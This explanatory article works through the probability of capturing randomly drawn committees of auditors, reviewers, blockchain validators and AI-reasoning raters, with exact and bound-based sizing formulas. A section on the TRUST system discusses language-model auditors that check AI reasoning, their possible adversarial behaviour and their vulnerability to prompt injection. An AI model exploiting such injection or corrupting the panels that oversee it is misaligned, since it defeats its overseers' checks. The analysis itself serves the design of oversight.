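# Sizing random committees of auditors or raters to limit the risk of capture

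## What is a captured committee, and why draw one at random?

A random committee is a small group drawn by lot from a larger pool to judge something on the pool's behalf. Conference organisers draw reviewers for papers, blockchain networks draw computers to confirm transactions, and a company can draw raters, human or artificial, to grade an AI model's output. Some members of the pool may secretly serve an adversary, meaning anyone who wants a particular outcome regardless of merit. A committee is captured when it includes enough of these members for the adversary to decide the outcome. Larger committees make capture less likely, and we can use probability theory to calculate how large a committee must be to keep the risk acceptable. Much of the exact analysis comes from blockchain research.

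Take a certification body with 400 auditors on its books. A manufacturer wants approval for an unsafe product and has 100 of the auditors in its pocket. The body draws 15 auditors at random, and they approve or reject the product by majority vote. On average 3.75 of the 15 will be corrupt, and the manufacturer needs eight. (The proportions come from *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018), whose running example is a consortium of 400 institutions, 100 of which collude to revoke payments they have made to the others.)

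Six quantities describe the problem.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | pool | everyone eligible for the committee | 400 |
| β | corrupt share | fraction of the pool that will vote as the adversary wishes | 25% |
| n | committee size | number of members the organiser draws | 15 |
| θ | capture threshold | fraction of committee votes that lets the adversary decide the outcome | one half |
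| ε | margin | θ − β | 25 percentage points |
| δ | risk target | highest acceptable probability of capture | say, 1% |

Counting all the possible panels of 15 gives a capture probability of about 1.5%, so this panel narrowly misses a 1% target.

### An accurate sample can still be a captured one

Two aims are easily confused here. One is that the committee should resemble the pool. Gaži, Kiayias and Russell, in *Fait Accompli Committee Selection*, a 2023 paper on blockchains, call a committee good if its corrupt share exceeds the pool's by less than a chosen tolerance. By a corollary in *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (2023), a committee drawn uniformly at random is good in this sense for any small tolerance, except with negligible probability, provided the committee grows fast enough as the pool grows.

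The other aim is to keep the adversary from winning. Suppose 45% of the auditors are corrupt and the panel has eight corrupt members out of 15, or 53%. The sample is fairly accurate, but the manufacturer gets its approval. If instead 5% of the auditors are corrupt and an unlikely draw puts five of them on the panel, they are over-represented more than sixfold but still lose under majority rule.

A committee's resemblance to the pool protects its decision only if the pool's corrupt share plus the tolerance is at or below the capture threshold. Protocol designers therefore add a second condition, which limits this sum. Gaži and colleagues report that it must be below one third in the Algorand blockchain and below one half in the Ouroboros family of protocols. The margin is defined as θ − β because that is the largest tolerance that still prevents capture.

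The two aims also require different knowledge. Gaži and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every possible set of corrupt members at once, so an organiser can promise a representative committee without any idea how many members are corrupt. To promise an uncaptured committee, the organiser must know something about β, because the margin depends on it. If β is above θ, a larger committee is more likely to be captured, because its corrupt share tends to be closer to β.

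### Capture and blocking

An adversary who cannot force a wrong decision may still be able to prevent any decision, which is called blocking. *A Two-Layer Blockchain Sharding Protocol Leveraging Safety and Liveness for Enhanced Performance* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-member committee that needs seven votes to decide. Six adversaries cannot reach seven votes on their own, but four can block every decision by refusing all proposals or staying silent, because only six votes remain.

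In general, if a decision takes q votes out of n, capture takes q corrupt members and blocking takes n − q + 1. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so any rule that makes capture harder makes blocking easier by the same number of members. For the panel of 15, assuming that approval and rejection both need the required number of votes:

| Rule | Corrupt members needed to capture | Chance of capture | Corrupt members needed to block | Chance of blocking |
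|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 1.5% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Two thirds | 10 | 0.06% | 6 | 14% |
| Unanimity | 15 | practically zero | 1 | 99% |

Raising the voting threshold from a majority to two thirds cuts the risk of capture about 25-fold, but roughly one panel in seven then has enough corrupt auditors to deadlock it.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a deadlock does. The organiser can often see a deadlock and draw a new panel, whereas a captured panel looks like any other panel that reached a verdict. Xu and colleagues use this difference in a protocol where a small group decides by unanimous vote and, if it is not unanimous, a larger group that contains it decides by majority. Members who voted to reject something that the larger group then accepts lose their place in the system, so an adversary can obstruct in this way only once per member. A member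 who fails to vote gets a mark, and loses its place only if it fails again within a set number of votes.

Deadlock can also become the norm. *Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier protocol, GearBox, that uses committees of only 72 members by raising the share of corrupt members needed for capture to 57%. But 65.78% of its committees then contain enough corrupt members to cause deadlock, and repairing a deadlocked committee takes hours or even weeks.

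The figures for GearBox look worse than the rule of n + 1 would suggest because its members are computers, and a corrupt one can send conflicting votes to different colleagues, which an auditor with one ballot cannot do. Zhang and colleagues explain that when members cannot do this, the capture and blocking thresholds need only add up to less than 1. When they can, the capture threshold plus *twice* the blocking threshold must stay below 1. If the two thresholds are equal, the limit for each is one half in the first case and one third in the second. This is the source of the "one third" in so much of the blockchain literature, and a human panel with a single public count has no reason to use it.

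When a panel approves or rejects a product, the threshold for capture can differ between the two outcomes. If the product stays off the market whenever the auditors fail to agree, then six auditors who withhold their votes under a two-thirds rule have rejected it. A rival manufacturer who wants a rejection therefore needs to capture only a little over one third of the panel. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) discusses the academic form of this, "torpedo reviewing", in which reviewers seek out papers they dislike to get them rejected. An organiser should work out θ separately for each outcome that somebody might pay for.

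### Corrupt members and honest mistakes

Committees also make mistakes when no adversary is involved. In a 2021 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a second, independent committee reversed 23% of decisions, and about half of the accepted list changed. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to calibrate a simulation. The reversals can be explained without bribery, because reviewers disagree and misjudge.

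An honest mistake is a wrong vote by a member whom no adversary controls. Independent mistakes can point in either direction and partly cancel out, while corrupt votes all push the same way. The usual argument for committees, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, is that several people together know more than one and so make fewer honest mistakes. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) set this argument aside by assuming that every expert knows the true value of a project, so one expert would be enough without outside influence. When the applicant can profitably offer bribes, the best committee has at least two members, even though the extra members add no information.

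In practice, corrupt votes and honest mistakes combine. Six corrupt auditors on a panel of 15 are two votes short of a majority. If two of the nine honest auditors mistakenly approve the product, it passes even though the manufacturer never captured the panel.

This happens most readily where a panel averages scores, as in peer review, because one inflated score can tip a close case. Li and colleagues simulate a conference with four reviewers per paper and find that a dishonest top score from an ally changes the decision for about 31% of the papers that receive one. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which simulates three reviews per paper, finds a smaller overall gain, with a paper's chance of acceptance rising from 25.0% to 28.2% when two authors agree to favour each other's work. A capture threshold therefore suits panels that count votes, but is only an approximation for panels that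 average scores. Keeping the corrupt members below θ stops them from winning alone but doesn't eliminate their influence.

### One reviewer, a fixed panel, a random panel

If the certification body gives every product to the same auditor, the manufacturer has to corrupt only one person. Drawing a single auditor at random for each product is better, but if 100 of the 400 auditors are corrupt, the draw still picks a corrupt one a quarter of the time.

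A fixed panel of 15 raises the requirement to eight people, but that is still only 2% of the pool, and the manufacturer knows exactly whom to approach. Gaži and colleagues point out that if a selection rule is predictable, an adversary will spend its whole budget on the future committee members, which makes the honesty of everyone else irrelevant.

With a random panel, the same eight corrupt auditors are nearly useless, because the manufacturer needs all eight on the panel for a majority and on average only 0.3 of them will be drawn. To have even odds of a majority, it must corrupt 200 auditors, half the pool. The auditors are no more honest or harder to bribe than with a fixed panel, but the manufacturer has to bribe many more of them, most of whom will not be drawn.

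Random selection works only if the adversary cannot predict or steer the draw. *Blockchain Scalability and Security* (2022) lists both conditions among its requirements for selecting a committee. It also requires an equal chance of selection for every candidate, since an attacker would otherwise concentrate on those with the best chances, and a way for anyone to check whether a supposed member belongs to the committee.

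Peer review shows how much random assignment can limit collusion. Many conferences let reviewers bid for papers and then assign them by a fixed formula that maximises the fit between reviewer and paper. Jecmen and colleagues note that a dishonest reviewer who knows the formula can manipulate the assignment, and that with the usual three reviewers per paper, two who collude can overrule the third. Li and colleagues simulated a ring of 20 colluding reviewers in a pool of 10,000. Under random assignment, collusion wins acceptance for 0.243% of the ring's papers. When the conference grants 30% of the bids that ring members place on each other's papers, the figure rises to 71.0%. A larger pool dilutes a ring of constant size under random assignment, but it gives almost no protection under bidding, because ring members can use their bids to get each other's papers.

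A random draw may pick someone who knows little about the subject, though the loss of expertise can be small. Jecmen and colleagues designed a partly random assignment and tested it on data from the 2018 edition of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It capped the chance of any particular reviewer getting any particular paper at 50% and kept 90.8% of the best achievable fit. But a uniform draw of four from 10,000 would give each reviewer only a 0.04% chance, so the partly random assignment also loses most of the dilution.

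### Neither tiny nor total

A very small committee can too easily be captured by chance. In the auditing example, two corrupt members are enough to capture a panel of three. This happens in about 16% of draws, compared with 1.5% for the panel of 15.

At the other extreme, the body could ask all 400 auditors to vote. The corrupt share of the committee would then be exactly 25%, and the draw would add no risk. Gaži and colleagues note that selection succeeds with certainty in this case. But the reason for having a committee is that 400 people shouldn't have to audit every product. Zhang and colleagues call this conflict the "size-security dilemma". In their example, a quarter of a pool of 1,000 is corrupt, which is only eight percentage points below the capture threshold of one third. To keep the risk of capture to about one in a billion, the committee needs 486 members, nearly half the pool,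 so the pool can staff only two committees at a time.

### Before and after the draw

This assumes static capture, in which the adversary corrupts people before the draw and the draw doesn't depend on who has been corrupted. In adaptive capture, the adversary first learns something about the result of the draw and then tries to corrupt the selected members. If the manufacturer learns the names, it faces a fixed panel again and needs to corrupt eight auditors instead of 200.

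ICLR went through this in November 2025, when a bug in its reviewing software exposed the names of reviewers and of the area chairs who weigh their reviews. ICLR (2025) reported that outsiders harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes, and in a later retrospective ICLR described reviewers who felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored the reviews to an earlier state and gave every paper a new area chair, so that attackers would no longer know whom to approach. They also considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided it would be too much extra work.

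## How is the exact chance of a captured or wrong committee calculated?

In a fair draw, every possible committee is equally likely, so the chance of capture is the number of committees with enough corrupt members divided by the number of all possible committees. In a smaller example than the certification body's, 20 people in a pool of 100 are corrupt, and an organiser draws a committee of five that decides by majority. The adversary captures the committee if at least three of the five are corrupt.

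### Counting committees

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of m, which equals m! / (k! × (m − k)!). The pool of 100 has C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 possible committees of five.

To build a committee with exactly three corrupt members, choose three of the 20 corrupt people, which gives C(20, 3) = 1,140 possibilities, and two of the 80 honest people, which gives C(80, 2) = 3,160. Every choice of the first kind can go with every choice of the second, so there are 1,140 × 3,160 = 3,602,400 such committees. The other rows of the table follow in the same way. (The last column is an approximation, explained below.)

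| Corrupt members | Number of committees | Exact probability | Binomial approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,040,016 | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 31,631,600 | 42.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 15,610,400 | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 3,602,400 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 387,600 | 0.51% | 0.64% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.021% | 0.032% |

The last three rows are the captured committees. There are 4,005,504 of them, so the chance of capture is 5.3%.

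For any pool, let K = βN be the number of corrupt people and q the number of votes that decides the outcome. Then:

P(capture) = [C(K, q) × C(N − K, n − q) + … + C(K, n) × C(N − K, 0)] / C(N, n)

The sum has one term for each possible number of corrupt members from q up to n. It is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which is built into common spreadsheet programs. With N = 400, K = 100, n = 15 and q = 8, the sum gives the 1.5% figure for the certification body's panel.

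That 1.5% is the risk for a single panel. If the manufacturer submits 100 unsafe products and each gets a freshly drawn panel, the chance that it captures at least one panel is 79%. An organiser who wants to limit the risk across the whole series has to set a much lower risk target for each panel.

### The binomial approximation

We can also picture the organiser drawing the five members one at a time. The first is corrupt with probability 20/100. If so, 19 corrupt people remain among the other 99, so the second is corrupt with probability 19/99. If both are corrupt, the third is corrupt with probability 18/98. Each corrupt member drawn slightly lowers the chance that the next member is corrupt.

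In a very large pool this depletion hardly matters, and every seat has the same 20% chance of going to a corrupt person. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of capture as 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%, where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to arrange three or four corrupt members over five seats. If a fifth of the pool is corrupt, the exact chance of capturing a committee of five is 3.8% for a pool of 25, 5.3% for 100 and 5.7% for 1,000.

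Both methods are in use. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021), a survey of blockchains that split their work among committees, lists the binomial for OmniLedger and the hypergeometric for RapidChain. According to *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023), the binomial should be accurate when the committee is small and both the pool and its number of corrupt members are large.

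The binomial is accurate only when the committee is small relative to the pool, and this matters most for strict risk targets because the error grows in the far tail. In the table, the binomial overstates the chance of three corrupt members by 7% and the chance of five by more than half. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) considers a committee of 240 drawn from a pool of 4,000 with 1,333 corrupt members, and puts the risk that at least half the committee is corrupt below 2.8 in 100 million. The exact figure is 2.7 in 100 million, while the binomial gives 7.2. The error is larger for Zhang and colleagues' committee of 486 from a pool of 1,000, where the exact risk is about one in a billion but the binomial gives about 15 in a million, more than ten thousand times as much.

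All these errors overstate the risk, which is usual when the capture threshold is well above the corrupt share. When the adversary needs very few members, the binomial can understate the risk. If a single corrupt member can block a decision, the exact chance of blocking in the example is 68.1%, while the binomial gives 67.2%.

The binomial is exact even for a small pool if the number of corrupt people in the pool is itself binomially distributed. *Carnot* (2023), which describes another blockchain protocol, shows this, and also shows that the hypergeometric applies when that number is fixed. If we know only that each of the 100 people is corrupt with probability 20%, independently of the others, the chance of capture is 5.8%, compared with 5.3% if we know that exactly 20 are corrupt.

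Shortcut formulas need checking against the exact sum. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* also gives an upper bound on the risk, e^(−n/12), for a pool that is just under one third corrupt. With 240 members this comes to 2.1 in a billion, but the exact risk is 13 times higher, so the formula isn't an upper bound, and an organiser who relied on it would draw too few people. The exponent appears to have been calculated with base-2 logarithms and then used with base e. The correct exponent is about n/17, which gives a bound of about 7 in 10 million for 240 members.

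### Odd sizes, even sizes and ties

With five members there is always a majority. With four or six, the vote can be tied, and the answer then depends on what a tie means. Here is the chance of capture for different committee sizes, again with 20 corrupt people in a pool of 100:

| Committee size | A tie defeats the adversary | A fair coin breaks ties | A tie suits the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
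| 3 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A larger committee is not always safer. Going from three members to four either cuts the risk to a quarter or nearly doubles it, depending on how ties are decided.

If a coin breaks ties, adding a fourth member to a committee of three does not change the chance of a captured or wrong decision, and neither does adding a sixth member to a committee of five. Removing a random member from a random committee of six leaves a random committee of five. If the six were not tied, one side led by at least two votes, so it still has a majority. If they were tied, the removal gives either side the majority with equal probability, as a coin would.

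In the auditing case, a tie would normally mean that the product isn't approved, so an even-sized panel is safer against the manufacturer but weaker against a rival who wants a rejection. With four auditors and 20% of the pool corrupt, the manufacturer would succeed 2.4% of the time and the rival 17.8%.

Ties also matter for large committees. The blockchain committee of 240 counts as secure only if more than half of its members are honest, so a tie is a failure. If a tie counted as secure, the risk of failure would fall from 2.7 to 1.3 in 100 million.

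### How the threshold changes the size

The capture threshold usually matters much more than the tie rule. In the committee of five, the chance of capture is 26% if it takes two corrupt members, 5.3% if it takes three and 0.54% if it takes four.

The committee size needed also depends heavily on the share of seats that is enough for capture. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* compares two such thresholds for a pool that is 25% corrupt, with a risk target of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The committee needs more than 600 members if one third of the seats is enough for capture, but 80 are enough if capture takes half.

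The designers raised the threshold from one third to one half by giving every computer a small tamper-proof log. A computer must record each message in the log before sending it, and must attach proof of the entry. This stops a corrupt computer from sending conflicting votes, the problem that had kept the threshold at one third.

Recomputing the figures confirms them. For a very large pool, a committee needs about 650 members under the one-third threshold. Under a majority threshold, it needs 79, the size used in the paper's experiments, and the risk is 0.86 in a million. The experiments also include a pool that is 12.5% corrupt, for which 27 members are enough, with a risk of 0.92 in a million.

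A committee drawn from a smaller pool can be smaller. The paper's consortium of 400 institutions could not supply 600 members. With 100 of the 400 corrupt, the exact calculation gives about 240 members for the one-third threshold and 65 for a majority. The 240-member committee would still occupy more than half of the consortium on every decision.

The paper defines a faulty committee as one with more than f corrupt members, where f is the number it can tolerate, but the sum in its formula starts at f. For a committee of 79 drawn from a very large pool, f is 39. Starting the sum at 40 gives a risk that meets the target, while starting at 39 gives 2.7 in a million, which does not. This one-member difference triples the calculated risk, so it helps to state the threshold as a whole number of votes before calculating.

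### Adding honest mistakes

So far, every honest member has voted correctly. Suppose instead that each honest member votes wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. A seat can now produce a wrong vote in two ways: it goes to a corrupt member, with probability β, or it goes to an honest member who makes a mistake, with probability (1 − β)e. The expected share of wrong votes is

w = β + (1 − β)e

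For a large pool, the chance of a wrong decision is the same binomial tail as before, with w in place of β. For a small pool, we first calculate the probability of each possible number of corrupt members, then, for each number, the probability that enough honest members err to make the decision wrong.

In the committee of five from a pool of 100, suppose that honest members are wrong 10% of the time:

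| Corrupt members | Probability | Mistakes needed for a wrong decision | Chance of enough mistakes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9% | 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 5.6% |
| 3 or more | 5.3% | none | 100% | 5.3% |

The total chance of a wrong decision is 13.4%, compared with 5.3% without mistakes. Committees with two corrupt members, which are not captured, now account for more wrong decisions than captured committees do.

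Honest mistakes also have a large effect on committee size. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that 10% of the human experts who check the reasoning of AI models are corrupt and that the honest ones err 30% of the time. The chance that a random member votes wrongly is then w = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. This leaves a margin below a majority of 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.13, compared with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if honest members made no mistakes.

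Hoeffding's bound, a standard formula that tends to overestimate the committee size needed, gives ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) members, where δ is the risk target and ε is the margin. For a risk target of 0.001, the size rises from 22 to 205 as the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.13. The exact binomial calculation for a large pool gives smaller committees, but they grow proportionally more, from 9 to 137 members (counting only odd sizes).

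An organiser may therefore gain more from training members to judge accurately than from vetting them for corruption. In this pool, lowering the error rate from 30% to 20% cuts the Hoeffding size from 205 to 72, while removing every corrupt member and leaving the error rate at 30% cuts it only to 87.

As with corruption alone, a larger committee increases the risk only if w is above the threshold. Under majority rule, w exceeds the threshold when honest members err more than 44% of the time if 10% of members are corrupt, or more than 33% of the time if 25% are corrupt.

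The formula is valid only under two conditions. First, the error rate must include only mistakes that help the adversary. If the adversary is a manufacturer, this is the rate at which honest auditors approve unsafe products, and it excludes safe products they wrongly reject. Second, the members' mistakes must be independent, which they aren't if the members share a blind spot.

### Mixed committees: TRUST

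TRUST is a proposed system for auditing the step-by-step reasoning that AI models write before they answer. It splits the reasoning into small steps and sends each one to a panel made up of a single type of auditor. Computer programs check arithmetic and run code, language models judge whether ordinary steps are logical, and human experts handle the hardest or most ambiguous steps. Each panel votes on its step, which passes if at least 66% of the vote is in favour.

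Each type of auditor has its own error rate and corrupt share. The first four columns below are from Huang and colleagues. The last column is the binomial result for a panel of five, where at least four must vote correctly because 66% of five is rounded up.

| Auditors | Share of steps | Error rate | Corrupt share | Chance that at least four of five are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 60–70% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
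| Language models | 25–35% | about 5% | 0 | 97.7% |
| People | 5–10% | about 30% | up to 10% | 39% |

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the last column that works just like the calculation for honest mistakes. It adds up over the possible numbers of adversarial members, and for each one it calculates the chance that enough of the others vote correctly. But their worked example for people is wrong. For five members, a 10% adversarial share, a 30% error rate and four correct votes required, they print 0.847. Their own formula gives 0.39:

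- With probability 0.9⁵ = 59.0%, none of the five is adversarial. At least four of the five are then right with probability 52.8%, which contributes 31.2%.
- With probability 32.8%, exactly one is adversarial. All four others must be right, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 24.0% and contributes 7.9%.
- With two or more adversarial members, four correct votes are impossible.

The total is 39.1%. The source of 0.847 isn't obvious. Requiring only three correct votes gives 0.73, and removing the adversarial members as well gives 0.84.

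The correction matters because TRUST accepts a chain of reasoning only if every step on the path from the question to the answer passes. If two sound steps on that path go to human panels, both pass 15% of the time, compared with 72% using the printed figure. The system can therefore send sound work back for repair. Rejecting a sound step at least errs on the side of caution, since a flawed step needs four wrong votes out of five to pass, which happens 6.6% of the time.

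Larger human panels would not solve the problem, because the expected share of correct votes is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, below the required 66%. The chance that a sound step passes does rise to 46% with 21 members, because rounding up to a whole number of votes raises the threshold less than it does with five members, where the threshold is effectively 80%. But the chance then falls to 28% with 101 members and 2.5% with 1,001.

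Huang and colleagues' result on committee size assumes majority rule and no adversaries. When each member has a 30% chance of error, it bounds the chance of a wrong decision at 57% with seven members and 19% with 21. These bounds are correct but loose, as the exact chances are 12.6% and 2.6%. If 10% of the members are adversarial, the exact chances rise to 23% and 11%.

The paper also claims that the system gives correct results with up to 30% adversarial participation. If 30% of the human experts were adversarial and the rest had a 30% error rate, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of votes would be correct, so a human panel would be wrong more often than right even under majority rule. The claim concerns a weighted total over all the steps, and it holds only if the expected total is far enough above the required one. The expected total can still be high enough, but only because programs and language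 models check at least 90% of the steps.

This relies heavily on the assumption that no language-model auditor is adversarial. Huang and colleagues offer no evidence for it, writing only that they "assume no adversarial behavior for automated systems". *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, makes the same assumption. Its analysis of payments also treats language models as always correct, although the paper gives them a 5% error rate elsewhere. Yet both papers warn that a single automated auditor is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads. If each language model in a panel of five had a 10% chance of being adversarial, the chance of at least four correct votes would fall from 97.7% to 84.4%.

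The formula also simplifies by counting every member equally, while TRUST draws auditors in proportion to the money they have deposited and weights their votes in the same way. Under TRUST's rule, the corrupt share that matters for choosing β is the adversary's share of the deposits. A few rich members could hold more than β of the deposits while being a tiny part of the pool.

### Members who don't vote

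The calculation also assumes that everyone drawn votes. In practice, honest auditors sometimes miss the vote because they are ill or have other work, while corrupt auditors are paid to attend.

Suppose the certification body draws 15 auditors, five of whom are corrupt, and six of the honest ones don't vote. The five corrupt auditors then cast a majority of the nine votes, even though they hold only a third of the seats.

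If six honest auditors are absent from every panel, five corrupt members are always enough to capture it. At least five members are corrupt in 31% of panels, so the chance of capture is 31%, up from 1.5% with full attendance. Most of the increase comes from only honest members being absent. If honest and corrupt members were equally likely to be absent, the nine who vote would be a random panel of nine, and the chance of capture would be 4.7%.

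The body can prevent this by setting the threshold on seats instead of votes cast, so that a decision takes eight votes however many of the 15 members attend. The adversary then needs eight corrupt members again. But if only nine members attend, eight of them must agree, and two corrupt members can block a decision.

| Rule | Honest members absent | Corrupt members needed to capture | Chance of capture | Corrupt members needed to block | Chance of blocking |
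|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, everyone votes | 0 | 8 | 1.5% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Majority of votes cast | 6 | 5 | 31% | 5 | 31% |
| Majority of seats | 6 | 8 | 1.5% | 2 | 92% |

As with any deadlock, this matters less if the organiser can draw a new panel. But a rival manufacturer who wants a rejection benefits whenever an honest auditor doesn't turn up.

A compromise is to count votes cast but require a minimum attendance. If at least 12 of the 15 must vote, the adversary needs seven corrupt members in the worst case, and the chance of capture is at most 5.3%. This rule is again vulnerable to blocking, because if three honest members are absent, one corrupt member can invalidate the vote by staying away.

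For planning purposes, an organiser who counts votes cast can replace the corrupt share with the share expected among those who will actually vote. If a fraction t of honest members vote and all corrupt members do, that share is

β / (β + (1 − β)t)

If 25% of the pool is corrupt and all corrupt members vote, but only 60% of honest members do, corrupt members cast about 36% of the votes. If only a third of honest members vote, the corrupt share reaches 50%, and no committee size will protect a majority vote.

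In TRUST, each member's vote counts as a share of the whole panel's deposits, so a missing vote has the same effect as a vote to fail the step. Members submit sealed votes and open them later, and anyone who submits a vote but doesn't open it forfeits their deposit for that round. This discourages members from withholding votes strategically, but an honest absence still makes a sound step less likely to pass. If one of five human experts drops out and the deposits are equal, all four others must vote correctly for a sound step to pass, which lowers its chance of passing from 39% to 16%.

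## How large must a committee be for a chosen level of risk?

With the exact sum, an organiser has to try one committee size after another until the risk falls below the target. A computer does this quickly, but the result doesn't show why one pool needs a committee of 50 and another needs one of 500. Probability bounds overstate the size needed, but they give it as a short formula that shows what the size depends on.

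### The Chernoff method

In the earlier example, the certification body has a panel of 15, and a quarter of the auditors are corrupt. For simplicity, we assume the pool is very large, so each seat has a 25% chance of going to a corrupt auditor, regardless of who fills the others.

Every possible panel gets a score that starts at 1 and triples for each corrupt member, so a panel with two corrupt members scores 9. A captured panel has at least eight corrupt members, so it scores at least 3⁸ = 6,561.

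On average, one seat multiplies the score by 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Because the seats are independent, the average score of a panel is 1.5¹⁵, or about 438. If more than 438/6,561 = 6.7% of panels were captured, those panels alone would push the average above 438. The chance of capture is therefore at most 6.7%.

Tripling was an arbitrary choice. Doubling the score for each corrupt member gives a limit of 11.1%, and the best multiplier, about 3.4, gives 6.5%. The Chernoff method consists of choosing the multiplier that gives the lowest limit. For a multiplier m, the limit is

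P(capture) ≤ [(1 − β + βm) / m^θ]^n

and the best choice is m = θ(1 − β) / (β(1 − θ)). Putting this into the formula gives

P(capture) ≤ e^(−n × D(θ‖β))

where D(θ‖β) = θ ln(θ/β) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − β)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the capture threshold equals the corrupt share and grows as the threshold rises above it. The method works only if the threshold is above the corrupt share.

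### Two formulas for the size

The risk target is met if e^(−nD) is at most δ, which means

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / D(θ‖β)

The Hoeffding formula from the previous section is simpler and uses only the margin:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

As a function of θ, the divergence D has zero value and zero slope at θ = β, and its second derivative is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is at least 4, because θ(1 − θ) is at most one quarter. Integrating twice shows that D is at least 2ε², so the Hoeffding size is never smaller than the divergence size.

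The table gives both for a risk target of one in a million. The last column shows the smallest committee size that meets the target, based on an exact calculation for a very large pool. In that calculation, a committee exactly at the threshold counts as captured.

| Capture threshold | Corrupt share | Margin (percentage points) | Hoeffding | Divergence | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 20% | 30 | 77 | 62 | 51 |
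| One half | 30% | 20 | 173 | 159 | 131 |
| One half | 40% | 10 | 691 | 677 | 553 |
| One third | 25% | 8.3 | 995 | 796 | 646 |

The divergence formula gives committee sizes 21–23% above the exact ones because it relies on the Chernoff limit, which overstates the risk of capture. The limit gives extra weight to captured committees with more corrupt members than capture requires, and some weight to committees that are not captured. With 131 members and a 30% corrupt share, the limit is 11 in a million, while the actual risk is 0.84 in a million.

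Hoeffding's formula overestimates the committee size by more, because it allows for the largest variance a vote can have, which occurs when half the pool is corrupt. This makes little difference when β and θ are both close to one half, as in the third row, but a large difference when little of the pool is corrupt. If 1% of the pool is corrupt, a majority committee needs 29 members by Hoeffding's formula, nine by the divergence and seven by the exact calculation.

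The divergence formula is also exact at the other extreme, where the adversary needs every seat. D(1‖β) is then ln(1/β), and the bound becomes βⁿ, the probability that all n members are corrupt. This case applies to groups that only have to raise an alarm, because one honest member is enough. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* uses such groups to monitor committee leaders. With up to a third of the pool corrupt, 13 members would keep the risk below one in a million. The paper suggests 40, which lowers the risk to about 8 in 10²⁰.

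### The margin costs more than the risk target

Hoeffding's formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the committee size. When the corrupt share rises from 30% to 40%, the margin below a majority falls from 20 percentage points to 10. The Hoeffding size then rises from 173 to 691 members, and the exact size from 131 to 553.

The Hoeffding size depends on the risk target only through the target's logarithm. With a 30% corrupt share, each tenfold reduction in risk adds about 29 members. The size is 87 members for a risk of one in a thousand, 173 for one in a million and 260 for one in a billion.

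An organiser whose committee would be too large to be practical should therefore try to widen the margin first. If 40% of the pool is corrupt, the committee needs 691 members. Accepting a hundred times the risk reduces this to 461, while removing enough corrupt people to lower their share to 35% reduces it to 308 at the original risk.

The same square makes the result sensitive to errors in the estimated share of corrupt members. An organiser who believes that 30% of the pool is corrupt when the true figure is 40% will draw only a quarter of the members needed. The next section covers such errors.

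### Small pools

The Chernoff method assumes that seats are filled independently, but they aren't when an organiser draws 15 different auditors from a pool of 400. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015) restates a result that Hoeffding proved in 1963 and that removes this difficulty. For any continuous function of the sample total that curves upwards (a convex function), the average is never higher when the organiser draws without replacement than when they put each person back before drawing the next.

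The score in the Chernoff method is such a function, since each corrupt member multiplies it by a fixed factor. In the earlier example of five members drawn from a pool of 100 with 20 corrupt, the average score with tripling is 5.20 for the actual draw and 5.38 for independent seats. The minimum score of a captured committee is the same in both cases, so the limit on the share of captured committees still holds. Both size formulas are therefore valid for any pool, even when the binomial calculation slightly understates the risk.

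Formulas such as Hoeffding's can, however, call for far more members than necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' example, 486 members from a pool of 1,000 are enough, but Hoeffding's formula gives 1,493, more than the pool contains.

Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, sharpened the bound by taking into account how much of the pool the committee uses up:

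P(capture) ≤ e^(−2nε² / (1 − (n − 1)/N))

The divisor shrinks as the committee grows, which lowers the bound. If L is the Hoeffding size before rounding, solving for n gives

n ≥ L(N + 1) / (N + L)

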